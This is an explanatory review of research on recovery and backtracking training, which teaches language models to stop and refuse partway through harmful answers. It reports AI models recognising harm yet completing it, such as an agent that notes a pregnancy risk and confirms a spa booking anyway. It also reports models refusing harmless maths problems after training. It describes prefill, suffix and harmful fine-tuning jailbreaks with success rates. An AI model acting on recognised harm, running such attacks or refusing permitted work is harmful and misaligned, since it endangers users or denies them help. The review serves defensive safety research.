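# What cheap recovery and backtracking training shows about whether language models already recognise harm

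## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for dangerous help. A model usually refuses in the opening words of its answer or not at all. Once an answer has begun with harmful material, the model tends to continue, even though it would have refused the same request at the start. A small amount of extra training can make the model stop partway and refuse. It is much less clear what we can infer about the original model from the fact that so little training is enough.

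In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) built 256 training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. In one, the answer to a request for step-by-step bomb-building instructions reads "Step 1: Gather phosphorus I cannot fulfill your request." This is not coherent English, and a human annotator would be unlikely to write it. Yet after training on such recovery examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, continued a harmful beginning in under 5% of tests, down from roughly half.

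The model may already have recognised that its half-written answer was harmful, and only needed to learn to stop. The training may instead have taught it to recognise the harm, or taught it something cruder that involves no recognition.

### How a model writes, and what safety training changes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the request and whatever part of the answer already exists, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

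$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\cdot\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdot\pi(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

This loop never deletes a token. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) treat this as a basic limitation of text generation. Their remedy was a special reset token that a model uses to discard what it has written so far and start again. The loop also processes tokens that someone else typed into the answer in the same way as the model's own.

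Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. This produces a base model, which predicts text and has not been trained to act as an assistant. A base model will often answer harmful questions. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues tried. Later training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Other methods use preferences between answers, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The part of this later training that teaches refusal is called safety training, and it reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers to the same instructions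 to zero.

It did so mainly by changing the first few tokens of the answer. The safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When Qi and colleagues compared the base and safety-trained models' next-token probabilities along the same ready-made harmful answers, the differences were concentrated in those first few tokens. The product above shows why this is enough to pass an ordinary safety test. If training drives the probability of the first harmful token to 0 and leaves every later factor at 1, the whole harmful answer has probability 0, but the model will still complete it for anyone who supplies the first token. Ordinary training does little to fix this, because people who write example answers do not start to comply and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

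A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's own answer, which the model must then continue. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists innocent uses, such as forcing a particular output format, skipping introductory phrases or resuming an interrupted answer. A prefill can also serve as a jailbreak, meaning an input or setting that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a harmful prefill of only 25 tokens cut refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens. Anthropic has since stopped accepting prefills of the final answer,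 starting with its Claude 4.6 models, but anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware can still prefill its answers with any text.

### Three grades of recognition

A language model might recognise harm in a request or in its own response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) distinguishes the harmfulness of a request, which is settled before any model responds, from the harmfulness of what a particular model then writes. Safety-trained models must detect something about harmful requests, or they could not selectively refuse them at the start of a response. The open question is whether they also recognise harm in their own writing, twenty or two hundred tokens into a response.

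"Recognise" is also ambiguous, with three possible meanings. Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence that a model recognises harm in a weak sense as evidence that it does so in a strong sense.

Harm is **readable** in a model if a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, can tell whether text is harmful. These internal states, or activations, are long lists of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer as it computes each token. Often the signal lies along a single direction, a vector in the activations that tracks a concept and that researchers can add or remove to test its effect. In the bomb example, an outside observer with a probe could tell that the answer had turned dangerous. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues built such probes for partial answers. They inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of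 an answer and used the internal states there to separate harmful from benign answers with over 99.5% accuracy.

That is impressive, but it is the weakest of the three grades. In *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields talk about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that an internal state can carry relevant information in an easily decoded format and still have no effect on behaviour. A linear probe therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the system uses it. Yetman (2025) gives an example in *Representation in large language models*. Someone who can only use a map of Toronto to mop up spilled milk is not using its information about the streets.

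A probe may be detecting something other than harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the last token of the instruction accounted for the readings along a supposed harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. Among the instructions used to find that direction, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

**Used recognition** means that the model's own computation draws on the information. For example, when a model is shown the half-written bomb instructions and asked whether they are harmful, it often answers yes. In a fuller example, an agent that operates a computer has to book a spa session for a colleague, Mei Lin. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub as 40 °C. Another says that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 tasks of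 this kind for *SEAM*. General-purpose open-weight and flagship models went through with the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned in writing first. When asked about the same pages, agents blocked the step. One DeepSeek model wrote the conflict into its reasoning in more than 80% of its harmful runs and still confirmed the booking. The proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs or fewer, though some achieved this partly by also leaving harmless tasks undone.

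An admission after the fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question is new input and may prompt a judgment that the model had not made while writing. DeepSeek's written reasoning is better evidence, since it stated the conflict before the model clicked. But Zhou and colleagues also ran a control in which the conflict concerned a budget rather than anyone's safety, and the actions reflected facts on the screen poorly there too, slightly worse than in the safety cases. So the gap looks like a general weakness in using facts to make decisions rather than a special indifference to harm.

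**Acted-on recognition.** At this grade, recognition of harm changes whether the model continues or stops. The model breaks off after "Step 1" because of that step's content, and would have continued if the step had come from a soup recipe. One can test for this by removing the information about harm and checking whether the model still stops. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, did this for harmful requests. When they removed a harm direction from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, its refusals fell nearly to zero. The same direction also separated harmful from harmless requests, though less strongly, in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Yoruba. Yet average refusal across three models was only 43.9% in those languages, against 87.9% in well-resourced ones. Aziz and colleagues stress that a model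 that fails to recognise harm and a model that recognises it without acting cannot be told apart by their behaviour alone.

A model's refusal or compliance does not show whether it recognised the harm. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that take images as well as text, scores recognition and refusal separately. It uses "informed compliance" for a model that mentions the hazard and helps anyway, and "blind refusal" for one that declines without any sign that it noticed the hazard. How often recognition and behaviour fail to match seems to depend heavily on the subject and the model. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), open-weight models identified a practice as wrong and still gave guidance on it in 4% of cases about trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested nine models on spoken requests and found that in seven of them, all open-source,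 most unsafe answers came from the model failing to understand the harm.

### Four explanations of the repair

According to the **latent-recognition hypothesis**, the model already recognised the harm in its continuation, and recovery training only brought out a response it could already make. On this view, recognising harm could already lead the model to refuse mid-answer, but something outweighed this, most plausibly its strong tendency to continue a text the way it began. If so, a small intervention should be able to make a model without recovery training stop, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

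The **new-link hypothesis** is that the model already recognised harm mid-answer, but this recognition had no influence on whether the next token began a refusal until training connected the two. Before then, it might have helped the model to answer questions about the text. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. It studied six models that reason in writing before they answer, and found harm readable at every point it sampled, while the internal push towards refusal stayed weak throughout the reasoning and then jumped at the start of the answer. A model like that could carry a clear signal of harm at token 200 but have no mechanism there for turning it into a refusal.

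On the **new-recognition hypothesis**, the model had no way of detecting harm in a partly written answer, and training supplied one.

Another possibility is a **habit**, tied to position or wording, that doesn't require the model to recognise harm in the continuation. Refusals can follow from very shallow cues. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. Text that begins that way rarely goes on to give instructions. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the base model Olmo-3-7B responded harmfully to either 42.4% or 0.2% of unsafe requests when its answer opened with "Okay", depending only on the punctuation and spacing around the word. Safety training may add more cues. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) argues that stock refusal phrases become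 associated with surface features of harmful requests, so models also refuse harmless requests that share those features.

A model could fit the recovery examples by habit, without evaluating what it had written. Each one pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer, which runs to at most 100 tokens before the refusal. The harmless examples mixed in with them have harmless requests. The rule "if the request was harmful and the answer is still short, switch to refusing" would fit all of these examples.

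The four explanations lead one to expect different things, though only as tendencies:

| | Training cost | Transfer to new kinds of harm | Transfer to later points in an answer | Internal states before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Latent recognition** | Very small; a nudge without training may do | Wide, wherever the model already recognises harm | Good, well past the depths in training | Harm in the continuation is readable, and can already trigger stopping |
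| **New link** | Small, but some training is necessary | Wide, if the link draws on a general harm signal | Uncertain; the link may form only at trained depths | Harm in the continuation is readable and perhaps used, but does not affect stopping |
| **New recognition** | Larger, and rising with the variety of harms | Poor outside the kinds in training | Fairly good for the kinds in training | No signal of harm in the continuation beyond what the request gives away |
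| **Habit** | Very small | Wide while the request looks harmful; fails when harmful text follows a harmless request | Poor if tied to position, good if tied to the request's wording | No particular prediction |

The small amount of training needed attracts the most attention, but it does the least to separate the four explanations, because three of them predict it. How far into a harmful response a model can still recover looks more promising. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that models with recovery training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. That fits poorly with latent recognition, but it is consistent with a habit tied to position or a link that formed only where training put it. The cleanest test would separate the effect of the request from that of the continuation, by placing harmful text after an innocent request and innocent text after a harmful one.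 The explanations could also each be partly true, with models responding to some harms through recognition they already had and to the rest through habit.

The answer bears on a long-standing claim about AI risk, that an AI could understand human values and still not care about them. If the model already recognised harm before the training, then a model that keeps writing past "Step 1" is a small, existing example of failing to act on what it understands, and a few hundred training examples largely corrected that failure. If the training taught the model to recognise harm, or only gave it a habit, the case is not evidence of a gap between understanding and action.

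## Training models on answers that turn from harm to refusal

Qi and colleagues wanted to explain why so many different jailbreaks worked on safety-trained models, not to learn whether models recognise harm. They traced the problem to safety training being concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Recovery training began as a test of this diagnosis. If it was right, a model with safety training on its later tokens should resist the same attacks. Researchers still build on this work, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), a defence for multi-turn conversations, treats the diagnosis as established.

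### How far into an answer safety training reaches

To find out where safety training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers to walk through token by token. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote one for each of their 330 harmful instructions. At each position $k$ they gave the base model and the safety-trained model the same request $x$ and the same preceding tokens $y_{<k}$, then compared the two sets of next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

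$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the safety-trained model puts more probability on tokens to which the base model gives little. Suppose the only possible continuations are a refusal and more of the harmful answer. If the base model gives the refusal a probability of 20% and the safety-trained model gives it 99%, the divergence is about 1.54. If the probabilities are 1% and 2%, it is about 0.004.

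The KL divergence was concentrated in the early tokens in both Google's Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a newer Llama model, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5. KL divergence compares only what the models are likely to write. A low value at token 30 means that safety training barely changed the output there, but it does not show whether the model's internal states register the harm.

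Refusal prefixes affected Gemma much as they did Llama. Starting the base Gemma's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%. With the shorter "I apologize", both base models still gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. The base models could already write the rest of a refusal, so safety training only had to make the opening phrase highly probable.

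If a model's safety depends on the opening of its answer, fine-tuning should also remove it easily. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The early tokens of the training answers produced by far the largest updates, because the model already gave the later tokens a fairly high probability. The researchers then repeated the attack with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. The penalty was strong for the first five tokens and weak after that. Attack success was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty and 86.2% with a weak penalty throughout. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also proposes protecting a small number of safety-related tokens during fine-tuning.

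### The training and its results

For the recovery training, Qi and colleagues assembled 256 triples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Most of the requests came from an existing collection of attacks on chatbots. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy with its safety training undone wrote the harmful answers. Each time a triple comes up in training, the software picks a random number $k$, shows the model the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and trains it to continue with the refusal. Half the time $k$ is 0, which makes an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise $k$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100.

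A model trained only on this might start refusing everything. The researchers therefore mixed in harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public data set, paired with the original model's own answers to them. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\; k\sim P_k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

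Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_H$ for the 256 triples, $P_k$ for the rule that picks the cut point, and $D_B$ for the harmless instructions $x'$ with their answers $y'$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws. Each $-\log \pi_\theta$ term is a loss that shrinks as the model gives the desired text a higher probability. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2, so the harmless examples received four-fifths of the total weight.

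The harmful tokens $h_{\le k}$ appear only as context, so the training never rewards the model for writing them. The original model wrote the refusal $r$ in answer to the same request, so the model only had to learn to produce it after harmful tokens. Training took about 160 updates, with 16 triples in each batch and ten passes through the data.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
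|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, main test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, main test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The suffix attack searches for a string of characters that, added to the request, makes the model likely to open with something like "Sure, here is". The sampling attack tries many settings for how the software picks tokens and keeps the worst answer. Recovery training helped least against the suffix attack, plausibly because that attack could adapt to the training. Qi and colleagues searched for new suffixes against the recovery-trained model itself, whereas the prefills were fixed texts.

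Every prefill in the table falls within the range of cut points used in training, so the results don't show how well recovery extends to later points in an answer, where other tests found it much weaker. They also leave out milder harm, because GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Training seemed to reduce helpfulness only slightly. In a standard comparison of answers to everyday instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

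*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tested whether more practice at refusing would be enough. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on requests paired with refusals, and another on the same pairs with the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer inserted before each refusal. Prefills of 25 to 100 tokens succeeded 75% to 84% of the time against the first copy and 4% to 21% of the time against the second, so extra refusals did not substitute for the harmful beginnings. The second copy also generalised somewhat from its single training depth. Attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time at 25 tokens, 9.0% at 50 and 20.9% at 100, which rules out a rule tied to one exact position but fits a habit that weakens as the prefill gets longer.

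The new behaviour survived fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, which raised attack success to 23.4% in the original model but only 2.1% in the recovery-trained one. A deliberate attack, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, weakened it more. The recovery-trained model then gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original.

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reuses the method, also cutting harmful answers at random points, and describes the result as reinforcing the model's ability to "catch itself". "Reinforcing" implies that the model already had this ability, which the results so far do not establish.

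### The request stays in view

Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about whether models already recognise harm. Qi and colleagues did not measure the effect of either feature, so both effects are inferred here.

The first is that the model had already been through Meta's safety training. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, explaining that they did not have Meta's training data and could not start from the base model. Llama-2-7B-Chat could already detect and refuse many harmful requests, so the 256 triples built on extensive earlier training. Training the base model on the same triples would show how much the success of so few examples depended on that earlier training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) instead added reflections on safety to the text used in pre-training. This cut a base model's attack success on a benchmark called JB-Completions from 9.89% to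 2.92%, before any fine-tuning. So a model can learn safer behaviour without a separate stage of refusal training. But because the reflections were part of pre-training, we can infer little from this result about how many examples an ordinary base model would need.

The other feature matters more because it makes the habit explanation possible. The model can still read the harmful request when it reaches the cut point. In half the draws $k$ is 0 and there is no harmful answer to judge, so the model can only base its refusal on the request. Many of the shorter cuts contain nothing harmful either. "Step 1:" could begin any set of instructions, and "Gather phosphorus" is alarming mainly because it follows a request for a bomb.

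To find out which text a recovery-trained model responds to, one could vary the request and the beginning of the answer independently:

| | Answer begins with dangerous instructions | Answer begins with a cake recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **Request for a bomb** | The training case: the model should stop whichever text it relies on | Stops if it relies on the request, continues if it relies on the answer |
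| **Request for a cake recipe** | Continues if it relies on the request, stops if it relies on the answer | The model should continue whichever text it relies on |

The test would need instructions that are dangerous whatever the request. With a phrase like "Gather phosphorus", a model might reasonably consider the request and answer together and stop only in the top-left cell. A mismatch between request and answer might also make a model break off, so the test needs a harmless mismatch for comparison, such as a cake request followed by instructions for changing a tyre. It would also have to include the original model on the same texts, since only a difference between the two models can be attributed to the recovery training.

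If the recovery-trained model stopped only when the request was harmful, the habit explanation would look strong, and the experiment would show little about whether the model recognises harm in its own writing. If it stopped in the bottom-left cell, it would have to recognise something about the continuation, but the other three explanations would still be possible.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from harmful training requests while keeping as much of the other wording as possible. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about accessing it "legally and securely". Llama-2 refused 22% of these rewritten requests before a version of the recovery training and 67% after it. When the harmless training examples came from Alpaca, the recovery-trained model also refused 51% of a set of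 grade-school maths problems, up from almost none. Much of this seems to come from refusal training in general, because training on plain refusals had a similar effect on a Llama 3 model with its safety training removed. Still, the results suggest that Qi and colleagues' helpfulness test missed a real rise in refusals of harmless requests, and that surface features of a request can cause many of the new refusals.

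Xue and colleagues then replaced the Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests built from the rewritten ones, so that training penalised the model for refusing on wording alone. Refusals of the maths problems fell to 1%, while prefill attacks on the main test set succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% before training. Most of the protection therefore remained even when training discouraged refusals based on wording alone. The model may still have relied on real harm in the request, which this experiment does not separate from harm in the answer.

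Lyu and colleagues kept the request fixed and changed what came before the harmful text. They cut a refusal at a random point and inserted the beginning of a harmful answer there. Against the model with recovery training, a 25-token insertion succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% when the same amount of harmful text came at the start of the answer. This gap means that the model's refusals don't depend only on whether the request is harmful. But the inserted text usually comes later in the answer, so the gap could be due to its position as much as to the content before it.

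*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) comes close to the bottom-left cell. It gave models harmless tasks involving harmful text. When told to check the text for safety first, every model produced far fewer harmful responses, and the models' actions matched their safety verdicts more than 93.5% of the time. This is some evidence for the paper's interpretation that the models can tell harmful from harmless content but do not always apply this ability unprompted. However, the harmful text came from the user rather than from the model's own half-written answer, and the instruction to check may have produced a judgment the models would not otherwise have made.

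Two other designs cross request and continuation differently. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) inserts an argument into a model's reasoning, for instance that a user asking for something harmful is an authorised safety auditor, or that a harmless request would assist a crime. These are claims about the request, so they do not test how the model responds to harmful instructions in the answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains models to override unsafe reasoning after harmful requests and over-cautious reasoning after harmless ones. A model could do this perfectly by ignoring its own continuation and judging only the request, so this training may strengthen the shortcut that the two-by-two test is meant to expose.

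### Why ordinary safety training leaves later tokens alone

A model may continue a harmful answer because it recognises the harm but gives it no weight. A simple explanation of how training could produce this behaviour, from work in 2025 and 2026, is that ordinary training has almost no effect on the later tokens of an answer.

Lyu and colleagues start from what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue a text in the way it began. When safety training shows the model a full refusal, the first token, "I", may be unlikely after a harmful request, so training has a lot to correct. Once the text reads "I cannot fulfill your", the next word is easy to predict and there is little left to learn. For a standard language model, the amount by which training raises the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability.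 This factor is 0.01 when $p = 0.99$ and almost 1 when $p = 0.001$.

The formal version assumes that beyond some position $t_c$, the base model gives each next token in the training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for a small $\epsilon$. Lyu and colleagues prove that changes in the model's scores then have little effect on the probabilities at those positions, with the squared size of the response below $2\epsilon$. A limited amount of ordinary training therefore changes the model's predictions for the early tokens but leaves its predictions for the later ones close to the base model's. The same reasoning covers DPO, even though DPO trains on complete harmful answers as well as refusals, because the later tokens of a harmful answer are also predictable from the earlier ones and so receive small updates.

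The theorem's assumption is much stronger than the data support. When Lyu and colleagues measured base models on the texts from the recovery experiment, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. Putting $\epsilon = 0.5$ into the bound gives 1, which holds for any language model. The measurements support the general tendency, but we can't use the theorem to work out how shallow a real model should be.

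The theory does explain why recovery examples are so effective. After "Step 1: Gather phosphorus", the model gives "I cannot" a very low probability, so training it to refuse there produces a large update at a position that ordinary training had barely changed. Lyu and colleagues confirmed that training can change a model's behaviour deep in a response when the examples provide a training signal there. They trained a model to recover from harmful text inserted into a refusal at the points where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text, and insertion attacks then succeeded only 3% to 6% of the time.

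Without extra training, Llama-2-7B-Chat switched from refusing to helping in more than 75% of these insertion attacks. Its behaviour therefore doesn't match the account in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), which models refusal as an absorbing state, meaning one that a model never leaves after entering it. Such a state is still a sensible target for training.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that scores whole answers for harm, as much reinforcement learning from human feedback does. Let $h_t$ be the expected harmfulness of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Young shows that the effect of training splits up by position:

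$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ shows how small changes to the weights affect a quantity, and the covariance measures whether the choice of token $y_t$ affects the expected harm. If a model's answers are always harmful when they open with "Sure" and always safe when they open with "I cannot", the first token determines the outcome. Token 20 can't change it, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Young calls the last position that affects the expected harm the harm horizon, and concludes that shallow training is the best solution to the usual objective, so more data or longer training would not fix it.

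The harm horizon depends partly on how often the model turns back after a harmful opening. Harm is settled early only if the model never turns back, since training could reinforce even occasional recoveries. Real models do not fit this extreme case. In Qi and colleagues' tests, 43% of the original model's answers did not receive the top harm rating even after a 40-token prefill. In practice, the training signal at later positions may be weak mainly because harmful openings are so rare during training.

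Young also works out what happens if training adds a penalty for failing to recover. For a position beyond the horizon, let $p_0$ be the base model's probability of starting a refusal there and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best achievable probability is

$$P^* = \sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(p_0) + \beta\big)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\sigma$ is its inverse. If $p_0$ is 0.001 and $\beta$ is 10, $P^*$ is about 96%. Nothing in the formula refers to recognising harm. The penalty applies to whatever partial answers the trainer selects, and any cue that picks those out would do. The formula also treats each partial answer separately, so it cannot say whether recovery will spread to harmful answers unlike those in training, which is where recognition would matter.

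Bach and colleagues describe shallow safety as incomplete learning. They argue that training signals weaken along an answer because later tokens depend on longer chains of earlier ones. The insertion training suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because it worked even deep into answers. Bach and colleagues also tested a change to decoding. At each step, they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base model and lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured more, in proportion to the difference. This cut the success rate of attacks with a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability.

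This suggests that safety training does have a weak but useful effect after the opening, and that amplifying this effect is enough to stop many harmful answers without new training. Of the results so far, this one fits the latent-recognition hypothesis best. But four tokens is very early in an answer, and the harmful request was still in the context. The effect may also have little to do with harm, since the tokens that the base model favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

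The training data may also contribute. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the recovery experiment, found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the features distinguishing a preferred answer from a rejected one are often in its early tokens. A model trained on such pairs would have little to learn from the later tokens.

On any of these accounts, a model can go on writing bomb instructions at token 40 without being indifferent to harm. It is continuing the text roughly as its base model would, because safety training changed little at that point. Someone who thinks that models understand harm without caring about it could reply that these theories only explain how that gap arises. That reply needs separate evidence that the model recognises harm at token 40, since a model could carry on to step 2 whether or not it recognised the harm. Young notes that a zero gradient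 shows where training applies pressure but does not settle how the model behaves there. It settles even less about what the model represents.

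## Training models to discard an unsafe answer and start again

Qi and colleagues' recovery examples built on Meta's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the reset token, avoided this by starting from two base models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. The assistant versions had already been through heavy safety training on private data, which would have made it hard to tell what the new method added.

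They hypothesised that a model may find it easier to judge a partly written answer than to foresee harm from the request alone. They expected this to work better for unsafe text, which is often easy to spot afterwards, than for mistakes in reasoning. They define backtracking as recognising a partial unsafe answer by producing the reset token. By this definition, a model that resets has recognised something unsafe in its answer, an assumption the results only partly support.

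### How the training works

The user sees only the text after the reset token, but the discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement. In the paper's main illustration, a user asks where to hide cocaine at work. The model begins "Maybe try hiding", resets, and then writes that it cannot help smuggle drugs into a workplace.

The safety data came from a public collection of requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The labels were noisy, so Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to keep only the pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. The filtering discarded about 90% of the data and left 1,367 pairs, which they mixed with 12,260 pairs about general tasks. In early trials, an equal mix of safety and general data made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

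Qi and colleagues had cut their harmful answers at random points, but Zhang and colleagues sampled beginnings of random length from each rejected answer until Llama Guard classified one as unsafe. They wanted the reset to come early, but not before the text contained some sign of harm. Whether the text indicates harm may still depend on the request, since "Maybe try hiding" could also begin a harmless answer about birthday presents.

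Training had two stages. In the supervised stage, let $x$ be the request, $u$ the unsafe beginning, $y^+$ the safe answer and $\rho$ the reset token. The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\rho,\, y^+ \mid x, u)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big]$$

The first term rewards a reset followed by the safe answer, and the second rewards giving the safe answer from the start. As in Qi and colleagues' training, the loss never rewards the model for writing the unsafe beginning $u$.

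The second stage used DPO, with two kinds of preference pair built from the same data. One kind prefers an unsafe beginning, a reset and the safe answer to the complete unsafe answer. The other prefers the complete safe answer to one that starts safely, resets and then turns unsafe. Within each pair the two texts share their opening. DPO compares the probabilities of whole texts, so the shared opening cancels and only the choice at the cut matters. Write $u'$ for the rest of the unsafe answer $y^-$, and $s$ and $s'$ for the beginning and the rest of the safe one. Training then pushes up two differences, each measured relative to the model as it was before this stage:

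$$\log \pi(\rho, y^+ \mid x, u) - \log \pi(u' \mid x, u)$$

$$\log \pi(s' \mid x, s) - \log \pi(\rho, y^- \mid x, s)$$

The request $x$ is the same in both, so the model can't use it to decide whether to reset. But the second difference has a loophole that weakens the apparent pressure on the model to attend to its own text. Its last term is the log-probability of a reset plus the log-probability of writing the unsafe answer after it. A model can make that sum very low just by never writing anything unsafe after a reset, however often it resets after safe text. Zhang and colleagues note that they could have added pairs in which a needless reset leads to another safe answer, but left them out for simplicity. Their training therefore penalises needless resets only when an unsafe answer follows.

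### Fewer unsafe answers, many more resets

The tests used 1,033 harmful requests from four public collections. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained control models on the same data without resets.

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers, control | Unsafe answers, with resets | Answers containing a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised, then preferences | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |
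| Gemma-2-2B | Supervised only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Supervised, then preferences | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

In their abstract, including the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Zhang and colleagues give Llama's starting rate of unsafe answers as 6.1% and call the new model four times safer, but their table doesn't support either figure. Llama's controls were at 5.2% and 5.3%, which makes the improvement about three and a half times, and 6.1% is Gemma's rate after reset training. Llama Guard both chose the training examples and judged the test answers, so the gains partly reflect that classifier's own standard.

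The method did little to reduce helpfulness. On a standard conversation test, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. Resets also helped when the software sampled tokens in proportion to their probability instead of always choosing the most likely one. The share of unsafe answers nearly tripled to 14.4% for the Llama control model, but rose only to 2.8% for the Llama model trained to reset.

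These were base models, so earlier assistant training can't explain the result, but training on the requests still might. The control models became safe on about 90% to 95% of harmful requests after training on the same safety pairs, and the second term of the supervised loss likewise trains the reset models to refuse from the start. The reset models therefore learned a good deal about which requests to refuse while they were learning to reset.

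### What sets off a reset

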